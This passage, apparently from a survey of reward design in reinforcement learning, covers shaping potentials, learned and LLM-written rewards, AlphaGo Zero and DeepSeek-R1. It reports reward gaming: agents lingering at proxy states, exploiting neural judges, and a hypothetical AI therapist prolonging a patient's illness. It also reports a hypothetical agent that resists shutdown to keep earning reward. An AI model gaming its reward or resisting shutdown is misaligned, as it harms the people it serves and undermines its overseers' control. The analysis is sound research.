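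Making the potentials larger doesn't solve this. The step into the goal earns the goal's reward minus the potential of the state before it, so large enough potentials make that step earn a negative reward. In the corridor, doubling the potentials makes it earn 1 − 2 = −1. Finishing is still the best policy, but a learner whose estimates start at zero would at first turn away from the goal.

Müller and Kudenko instead add the same constant, b / (γ − 1), to the potential of every state except the final ones. This adds b to every hint except the last. The right choice is

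b = (1 − γ) · starting estimate − ordinary reward per step

For example, suppose the reward for each step is −1, the estimates start at zero and γ is 0.95. Then b is 1, which cancels the −1. The constant is 1 / (−0.05) = −20, so the last step of any run gets an extra reward of 20.

In a grid world where only the goal earned reward, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b had the right value. When every step carried a penalty, the right value led to very fast learning in some runs and none in others. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero in the last state of a run that ran out of time. The agent therefore earned the large final hint there too, and some agents kept returning to a place where time had once run out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the usual potential in the last state when time runs out, which leaves a small discrepancy in the total.

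The constant also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, a standard test, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car must slow down to change direction. Of the constants tested, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable solutions, and b = 1, which cancels the cost of each step, gave the best ones. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, every positive b ruined performance.

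The constant carries no information about which states are better than others, so the designer's knowledge of the task was the same in all of these runs. Yet the constant, which has no bearing on the task, determined whether the agent could use that knowledge.

Another weakness of smoothly varying potentials is that discounting can outweigh a small improvement. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.005 earns a negative hint. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potentials grow exponentially towards the goal.

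Wiewiora warned in 2003 that a poor potential could slow learning, since starting estimates strongly affect how long an agent takes to find the goal for the first time. If they are too low, that time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares kinds of hint for a running humanoid robot, reports that the safe form made learning only marginally faster but tuning much easier.

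Adding a potential cannot correct a faulty task reward, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Under Isele's driving reward, a car that crashed every 110 metres would still score the same as one that never set off, even if a designer added potentials for good driving. Müller and Kudenko similarly point out that if the original reward doesn't favour reaching the goal over other ways of ending an episode, potential-based hints cannot create that preference.

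### Rewarding the means as well as the end

Potentials keep a designer's view of the means separate from the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward mixes the two. A terminal goal is something people want for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something they want because of what it leads to. Apart from changes of scale and added constants, which make no difference here, their mixed reward is

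mixed reward = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

Here r is the true reward, and V* is the value of a state, meaning how much more reward than average the agent can expect from there under the best policy. β sets how much the two are mixed. When β is 0, the agent gets the true reward, and when β is 1, it is rewarded only for being in promising states.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay for any number of steps or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

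Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97, because the agent there has finished waiting and is about to collect the large reward. If the reward then mixes in 3% of the value, so that β is 0.03, the instrumental goal earns 0.97 · (−1) + 0.03 · 97, or about 1.94 per step, instead of −1.

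| Policy | True reward per step | Mixed reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1.94 |

An agent that maximises the mixed reward will stay at the instrumental goal for ever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

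The instrumental goal in this example is valuable, and V* measures its value correctly. The harm comes from rewarding the agent for being in a promising state instead of for getting there. Klassen's lecture recommends approximating V* when choosing potentials, because a perfect match would make learning easy. The same values would do no harm here if they were used as potentials. An agent that stayed put would earn no hints, since its potential would never change, and over a full round the hints would cancel.

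Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for this three-state example, but they also expect trouble in other tasks where the states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to stay in or return to. Many tasks fit this description, since finishing a task often ends the chance to earn more reward.

Designers can create such a mixture by hand when they reward progress, and a program can create one when it learns a reward from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she likes their taste and never look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning rewards can learn V* itself, the case where β is 1. This happens when people compare single steps by where they lead, but the method assumes they judge only the immediate reward.

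They found real instances in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It received learned reward for being at the top of the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It received learned reward for this but no points in the game, because scoring required jumping up to catch the suspect.

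Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might keep getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because each short success earns reward and a cured patient would leave. If users want an agent to shut down, and its reward partly reflects that wish by rewarding each step towards shutdown, the agent might have a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps.

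## Rewards tuned by trial and error, by people and by language models

Most designers tune a reward by trial and error rather than relying on a theorem. They write a formula, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and adjust the formula until the behaviour looks right. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 of them had refined their latest one this way. Most judged the reward by watching the trained agent or by plotting a measure of its performance. Seven had found the agent exploiting a loophole in the reward and closed it, and 13 had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too soon.

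The designer makes each adjustment in response to what one learner did in one environment, so the finished formula depends on that learner as well as on the designer's view of the task. Much of the evidence on how strongly it depends on the learner comes from a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

### The best reward for a given learner

The grid is six squares by six, with some walls. Food and water are in two different corners, chosen at random and then fixed. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then has a one-in-ten chance of returning at each step. The task metric is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger, so drinking doesn't directly add to the score.

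Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used this world to study the origin of rewards in animals. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but an animal also finds exploration and play rewarding, probably because they helped its ancestors to reproduce. The paper's framework has a learner A, a range of environments E and a fitness function F, which scores the learner's whole history. The best reward is then

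r* = the reward r that maximises the average, over environments E, of F(history of A learning from r in E)

Nothing in this definition requires the reward to resemble F. It has only to make this particular learner score well on F.

The learner in the experiment used Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and ran for 75,000 steps. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions.

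| State | Counts towards the metric | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Rewards that copied the metric, positive when the learner was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. The learner probably explored too little without the penalties that Sowerby and colleagues recommend.

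Giving the hungry states a negative value helped, but the best rewards also depended on thirst. In the table, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when a hungry agent is also thirsty. Every reward that outperformed the best one without a thirst penalty had some penalty of this kind, and performance peaked when it was 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they made drinking so attractive that it didn't eat enough.

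In a second experiment the food was in closed boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 rewards encouraged the agent to open boxes from the start, before doing so could raise its fitness. By the time the food appeared, the agent already knew how to get it.

A learner that always found the best policy would not need such help, since no reward could make it score higher than using the metric itself as the reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer should choose the agent's reward to make up for the agent's limits. The 0.04 for thirst therefore reflects the designer's belief about the task, that water leads to food, and about the learner, that it will be slow to discover this unaided.

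### Rankings that change with the learner

A hint that suits one learner may not suit another. Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of Hungry Thirsty with runs of 200 steps. They gave each of the four states one of nine values between −1 and 1, and discarded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of the remaining 5,196 rewards, and scored each reward by the number of steps without hunger over 2,000 training runs. They then repeated the experiment with one learner setting changed.

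They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, two rewards picked at random appear in the same order in both rankings with probability (1 + τ) / 2.

| Change to the learner | Tau | Chance that two rewards keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
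| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |

One of the rewards was 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 in every other state. In a thousand further trials, agents trained on this reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor γ was 0.8, and about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Some of this is expected, because changing γ can change which policy is best, as it did for the robot against the wall. But changing the learning rate reordered the ranking almost as much, even though the learning rate sets only how far the agent moves its estimates after each step and has no effect on which policy is best.

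Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards people wrote, tau between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. It was highest for PPO and A2C, and the plain metric was the best of the 107 rewards for both algorithms.

Because the score covers all of training, the study largely measures how fast agents learn, and rewards that differ a lot after 2,000 runs might differ less after many more. Even so, a comparison of two algorithms isn't fair if someone tuned the reward using only one of them. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm that the designer can tune like any other.

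### What thirty experts submitted

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, work on Hungry Thirsty for an hour each. The experts knew the metric. They set the four reward values, chose an algorithm and its settings, trained agents and submitted their best combination. The ten highest scorers received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on the six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four grid.

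Every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone, but 97% of the experts added hints. They tried about four different rewards on average.

The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward, in every layout of food and water, and checked whether it did as well on the metric as the best policy for that metric. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed. With the two in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. The layout changed at random each time an expert trained a new agent, so someone who trained only a few agents may never have seen the hardest layout.

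The team also looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose submission worked in at least the easy layouts. It retrained agents on all of these experts' rewards, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 experts (68%), an abandoned earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One expert abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

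The 68% figure shows that hand-tuned rewards often transfer badly, but not that 68% of the experts chose badly for their own agents. The test ignored the algorithm each expert had chosen, so an expert who picked the right reward for that algorithm could still count as having overfitted. An abandoned reward also had three chances to beat the expert's final choice, and a margin of 20,000 steps out of a million was enough. The 53% figure is stronger evidence of error because it concerns which behavior the reward favors, not how quickly an agent learns it.

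### An agent that never leaves the water

One of the faulty rewards came from an expert who reasoned about the states one at a time. The expert gave 1 to the best state, "not hungry, not thirsty", and −1 to the worst, "hungry, thirsty". The expert thought it better to be hungry than thirsty, and so gave 0.3 to "hungry, not thirsty" and −0.35 to "not hungry, thirsty". In the order of the earlier table, the reward is [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

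Adding up the rewards from a trip to the food, without discounting, shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, as in the hardest four-by-four layout, and the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so the agent eats about ten times, becomes thirsty on the last, and then walks back to the water.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Expert's reward | Singh and colleagues' best reward |
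|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.7 | −0.09 |
| Eat, still not thirsty | 9 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Eat, and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 1.0 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.0 | −0.45 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| **Whole trip** | 29 | **2.65** | **4.95** |
| **Stay and drink instead** | 29 | **8.7** | **−0.29** |

This trip is also lucky, because 61% of the time the agent gets thirsty on the way out and has to turn back without eating.

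The agent stays at the water because of the differences between the four reward values, not because the value for standing there is positive. Every run lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from all four values would lower every policy's return by the same amount, and the agent would still stay at the water. Under the expert's reward, a hungry agent gains 1.3 a step by not being thirsty and only another 0.7 by eating. In Singh and colleagues' best reward, the corresponding figures are 0.04 and 0.51.

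The expert's judgements are reasonable for single moments, but the expert mistakenly treated a reward as a grade for a state. The agent adds rewards up over time, so it can collect a moderately good one again and again. Of the experts, 83% said something that showed they were rating states this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation or how often the agent would visit a state. One expert explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. It failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

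Booth and colleagues see this as a reason to treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it, the idea behind inverse reward design. Their evidence comes from one-hour sessions in a single small world. On the other hand, the experts had an exact metric to work with, which many real designers lack.

### Language models take over the loop

Like people, a program can design rewards by trial and error, but it can run many more trials. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that runs in a loop, using GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots.

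1. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task, the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes, and some general tips on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, each with its components listed separately.
3. The program trains a policy on each reward in the simulator and scores the policy with the task's fitness function.
4. It takes the best reward and summarises how each of its components, and the score, changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this summary "reward reflection".
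5. GPT-4 receives the summary with some advice, such as to rescale or drop a component whose value hardly changes, and writes 16 new versions.

The team ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, or 400 rewards in all. The searches have the same structure as Singh and colleagues', but a language model proposes the candidates.

The tests covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, including a four-legged walker and pairs of human-like hands. On 24 of the tasks (83%), the generated rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' designers, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. When GPT-4 was given only the score, without a breakdown by component, the average on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. The team also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first used a generated reward to teach it to turn the pen to random positions, then trained it further on the spinning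 sequence. Without both stages, it could not complete one spin.

In the comparison with people, Ma and colleagues used algorithm settings already tuned for the human rewards, which put the generated ones at a disadvantage. But the search had chosen the generated rewards by training with those same settings and scoring with the metric that decided the final comparison, which gave those rewards an advantage. Given Booth and colleagues' results, the same rewards might not win with another learner.

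Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that correlated negatively still did much better than the human ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. In support, they found that starting the search from a human reward, even a poor one, gave better results than either the human reward alone or the ordinary search.

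A high score does not mean that the formula makes sense. The paper prints a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, to which the search had added an "angular velocity penalty" for speeds above 0.5. The penalty is

0.2 · exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5))

which shrinks as the speed rises. At a speed of 0.6 it costs the robot 0.12, and at 1.5 it costs about 0.001. The name suggests that faster spinning costs more, but above the threshold the formula does the opposite. The search had no reason to object, since it keeps whatever raises the score. Anyone who reviews generated rewards has to check what each term does and not just what it is called.

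Trying hundreds of rewards also takes a lot of computation, and later systems are designed to use less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one that produces a quarter of each batch of rewards by moving a component from one earlier reward into another, without calling the language model. In LaRes, agents with different rewards share a single store of experience, which the program rescores under each reward.

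### Where generated rewards fail, and what repairs them

*Eureka*'s robot tasks had a score that the search could gradually improve. Tasks that require several steps in order, with reward only at the end, are a harder test. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for nine small grid worlds of this kind. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Haiku either wrote a single reward or revised it up to three times after short trial runs of 500 attempts. The table gives average success over ten training runs for four of the worlds.

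| Task | No hints | Hand-written hints | Model, one attempt | Model, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 29% | 31% | 87% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 63% | 38% | 54% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 18% | 20% | 23% |

The 58% for DoorKey is an average of results that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Training with the same reward again gave nearly the same result, so success depended almost entirely on which reward the model wrote. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without hints.

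One recurring fault was too many small rewards. One DoorKey function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. It succeeded about 5% of the time. The other recurring fault was misunderstanding the simulator, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

The repair procedure checked for simple signs of failure after each trial run. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning that the agent was probably collecting hints without finishing the task. If both were below 0.1, the model received a warning that its hints might be too weak. The model then rewrote the reward function.

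Further tests suggest that the diagnosis mattered less than it seems. When the model was given the same numbers without warnings or advice, success fell to 69% on DoorKey and 12% on KeyCorridor. Restoring a fixed list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the particular reward, brought success back to 88% and 71%. The researchers then gave three models that list and a complete description of the simulator before their first attempt.

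| Model | DoorKey, first attempt → revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

First attempts were now much better, and every reward that the team evaluated used the simulator's fields and actions correctly, so a good part of what had looked like bad reward design was due to a poor briefing. Revision raised average success in five of the six cases and lowered it in one, but none of the differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. A small search in the style of *Eureka*, with the same number of model calls and training runs, did at least as well as diagnosis.

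Diagnosis can also make results worse. Running tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded success as zero even though the average reward was around 2,000. It therefore warned of cheating after every trial, and the model then removed hints that were working. On a one-legged hopping robot, this procedure reached a return of 525, while training for the same total time with no generated reward reached 882.

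When rewards are tested also affects which one looks best. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, treat generated rewards as hypotheses that a weak learner may be unable to test. For example, a learner that never reaches a cabinet handle can't show which reward is better for pulling it. At several points in training, the researchers copied the learner, trained each copy briefly on a different reward, and compared the copies on the task metric. Early in training, the rankings were unstable or favoured a dense reward that later lost to one closer to the real task.

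On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, a short warm-up on the dense reward before switching to the reward closer to the task raised the final success score from 0.02 to 0.16. A warm-up twice as long raised it only to 0.09. With rewards written by language models, the best schedule varied between batches of candidates, and Wu and colleagues do not claim a rule that fits all of them. The results are noisy, but they support Singh and colleagues' point that how good a reward is depends on the learner, and they extend it to the same learner at different stages of training.

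### Rewards that nobody can try out

All these procedures depend on training agents and seeing what happens, which is slow in a detailed simulator and may be unacceptable with real patients or real traffic. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, asked how well a language model, Gemini 3, can write a reward without any trials.

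They used three of the simulators from Pan and colleagues' study of faulty proxies, for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Each had two alternative "true" rewards. In the insulin task, for example, one prioritised health risks and the other prioritised the cost of treatment and the risk of death. To evaluate a generated reward, they ranked the same 500 runs by that reward and by the true one, then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced this measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and tested it as an aid for 11 practitioners choosing between rewards in Hungry Thirsty.

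Simply asking a language model for a reward worked badly for some objectives, even when the request included a very detailed description written by another model that could see the true reward's code. The coefficient was 0.21 or lower for the first true reward in each simulator. For the second, it was 0.58 in the pandemic task, 0.84 in the insulin task and 1.00 in the traffic task, where the goal was only a high average speed. A description can name every consideration and still leave the reward's writer to turn them into numbers, as the experts in Hungry Thirsty had to.

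The researchers' own method, EARS, divides the work in two. First, one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the rules. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a run. The program then invents pairs of runs by picking totals within those ranges, and asks which is better: few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, say, or more cases under lighter rules. It prefers to ask about pairs on which its current candidate weights disagree. From the answers it learns a weight for each feature, so that

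reward = w_1 · feature_1 + w_2 · feature_2 + …

Comparing whole runs avoids the error of grading single moments, because each total already includes the accumulation.

When a language model answered the questions, using the same detailed descriptions, the coefficient for the first insulin objective rose from 0.21 to 0.84. The coefficient for the first traffic objective barely rose, from 0.17 to 0.20, and it fell from 0.27 to around zero when the description was more like one a careful person might write. No human stakeholders took part. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could sensibly judge invented runs, some of which may be physically impossible.

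The team trained no policies on the finished rewards, so a high coefficient shows only that a reward ranks a sample of runs correctly. As in Pan and colleagues' study, a strong agent may still find unusual behaviour for which that reward differs from the true one. Writing a reward without trials avoids the danger and expense of testing, but designers lose the chance to see an agent exploit the reward before anyone relies on it.

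### What people still supply

Designers still make choices when a language model writes the reward. In *Eureka*, people defined the score used to select the best reward. For the humanoid robot, that score was distance covered per step, which does not measure how the robot runs. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's description of what was wrong with each version's movement. The resulting robot ran a little slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who watched both versions preferred it. They evidently cared about something the score left out, and more searching against the same score would not have found it.

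The score can also determine what the task is. The description of one door task in *Eureka*'s benchmark names it "DoorOpenInward" but then explains that an open door has to be closed. GPT-4 received this contradiction uncorrected. Only the success test, a door-handle distance above 0.5, could determine which candidate rewards counted as good.

People also supply the simulator, which determines what a reward can refer to and which mistakes will show up. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the simulator gave the reward function the agent's location, what it was carrying, and short descriptions of events. Removing the descriptions raised average success on KeyCorridor from 55% to 87% over five runs, apparently because the model had been writing rules that depended too closely on them.

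The prompt adds further assumptions. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robots that move among people, first gives the language model the metrics, the constraints and a simplified reward from an earlier human-designed system. The model can change that reward to any extent, but the search starts from the earlier designers' view of how a robot should behave in a crowd.

Models are now taking on some of this work as well. For a comparison in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra built the task environment and the evaluator before it began a *Eureka*-style search. It then tried two rewards in each of two rounds and compared the candidates by its own judgement instead of a fixed rule. This way, a person can specify a task without writing a reward or a metric. But if the agent misunderstands the task when it builds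 the evaluator, the search will favour rewards that fit the misunderstanding, and the scores will still look good.

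## Training on results alone

Each hint in a reward, whether a person or a language model wrote it, reflects an assumption about how to do the task. A designer who distrusts such assumptions can leave out the hints and reward only the final result, as evolutionary roboticists did with aggregate scores. This has worked very well for Go and mathematics, but badly for the board game Diplomacy.

### Go without human games

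In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. Its designers had also given it hand-coded features of the position and a fast, simple policy for playing a position out to the end.

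In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) removed all of this. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with a random neural network and played only against itself. Its only inputs were the stones and the recent history of the board, and it received a reward of 1 for winning a game and −1 for losing.

This reward provides at most one bit per game, but learning did not stall. In self-play one side always wins, so even the first random games contained successes. The program also learned from every move. Before moving, it used the network to simulate 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choice and the eventual winner. Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing, the error for one position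 is

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The second part is a dense signal, but it comes from the rules and the program's own search, and contains no designer's idea of good play.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days then won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

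The match against Master is a better test of what human knowledge contributed than the 100–0 result, which partly reflects a better network. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on the same data, a newer design added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the handwritten features and the fast policy. AlphaGo Zero led Master by only 327 points.

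The team also trained a network of the same design on human games from the online server KGS. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network did, getting a record 60.4% right on games it had not seen, and it better predicted the winners of professional games. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training. Agreement with experts is a proxy for playing well, and ranking the two players by it would have put the weaker one first.

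AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

### Reasoning without worked examples

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model in *DeepSeek-R1*. Developers had usually trained a base model to imitate worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. The team skipped this step for R1-Zero because they hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". They add that people's written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that a model would benefit from learning.

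The reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming, it depended on how the code performed on tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between set markers. Neither reward measured the content of the reasoning. Both are verifiable rewards, meaning that a fixed check computes them.

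For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm, called GRPO, compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format, each correct one gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, their scores are equal and the algorithm learns nothing from them about how to answer the question.

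This is the bootstrap problem again, and R1-Zero avoided it because its base model could already solve some of the problems. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, all 16 attempts fail only about 7% of the time, but if it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, all 16 fail 99.8% of the time.

The model started with 15.6% accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. After 10,400 updates it reached 77.9%, or 86.7% when the team combined the answers from several attempts. The model's reasoning grew longer over training. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although neither was part of the reward.

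But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The base model had learned mostly from those two languages, and the reward did not favor using only one. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and at general questions. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the reward had the wrong scope, because it covered only part of what DeepSeek wanted from a model.

The team reintroduced human guidance for the next model, R1. They collected R1-Zero's correct and readable attempts, and people rewrote some in a more conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite thousands more, which people checked. The team trained the base model on these rewritten attempts, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on a wider mix of examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. The table shows scores, in percent, at four points.

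| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

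The examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, a drop Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. The final R1 slightly outscored R1-Zero on AIME but remained well behind it on the Chinese olympiad. These results are consistent with the hypothesis that human patterns limit exploration but don't prove it, because the later stages also changed several other things.

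One of those changes was an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test this reward slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because people prefer readable text. They wanted readability as well as accuracy, so they added it to the goal.

The examples also passed on the team's preference about voice. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because the team believed users find this more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that using "I" may also lead users to trust the model too much, and say the lively style reflects DeepSeek's choices rather than human-like intelligence.

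### Rewarding steps or answers

R1-Zero's accuracy reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The alternative is a step reward, or process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning.

If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about 11% of the time. When an attempt goes wrong at the ninth step, an outcome reward also makes the eight correct steps before it less likely. A step reward could credit those eight and penalise only the ninth.

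An outcome reward can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess would be rewarded between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Sound steps should appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so much of this noise averages out over many attempts, but needing more attempts slows learning.

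Rewarding each step requires a judge, which for long reasoning is usually another neural network. Guo and colleagues decided against using neural networks to judge either steps or answers in reasoning tasks, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. Retraining the judge also takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

They describe a related difficulty with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt will turn out. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final result is hard to predict from the early text. A judge that scores each step would face the same uncertainty. Penalising every wrong turn may stop the model from exploring, while rewarding corrections may teach it to make mistakes so that it can correct them,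 much as the simulated cyclist rode in circles to collect the reward meant to guide it.

DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO offers some evidence on this. PPO's λ (lambda) setting controls how far it relies on its running estimates to assign credit. At the usual value of 0.95, the direct influence of the final result shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so a token 100 places back receives less than 1% of it. At 1.0, the final result counts in full for every token. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 and nearly as well with λ at 1.0. The test used one fairly small model, and PPO might have done better with a better estimator.

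In principle, step rewards can leave the best policy unchanged even if the judge is poor. If the judge estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward is the change in that estimate, the rewards are potential-based hints. These don't change the best policy as long as the estimator stays fixed and the final potential is zero. If the judge instead rates how correct each step looks, the rewards may change the best policy.

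### When the other players are human

In Go and mathematics, the result does not depend on anyone's habits. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Everyone moves at the same time, and units can support one another, so players need to cooperate as well as compete. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

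Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games and no shaping reward. If a game ends in a draw, player i's score is

score = C_i² / Σ C_j²

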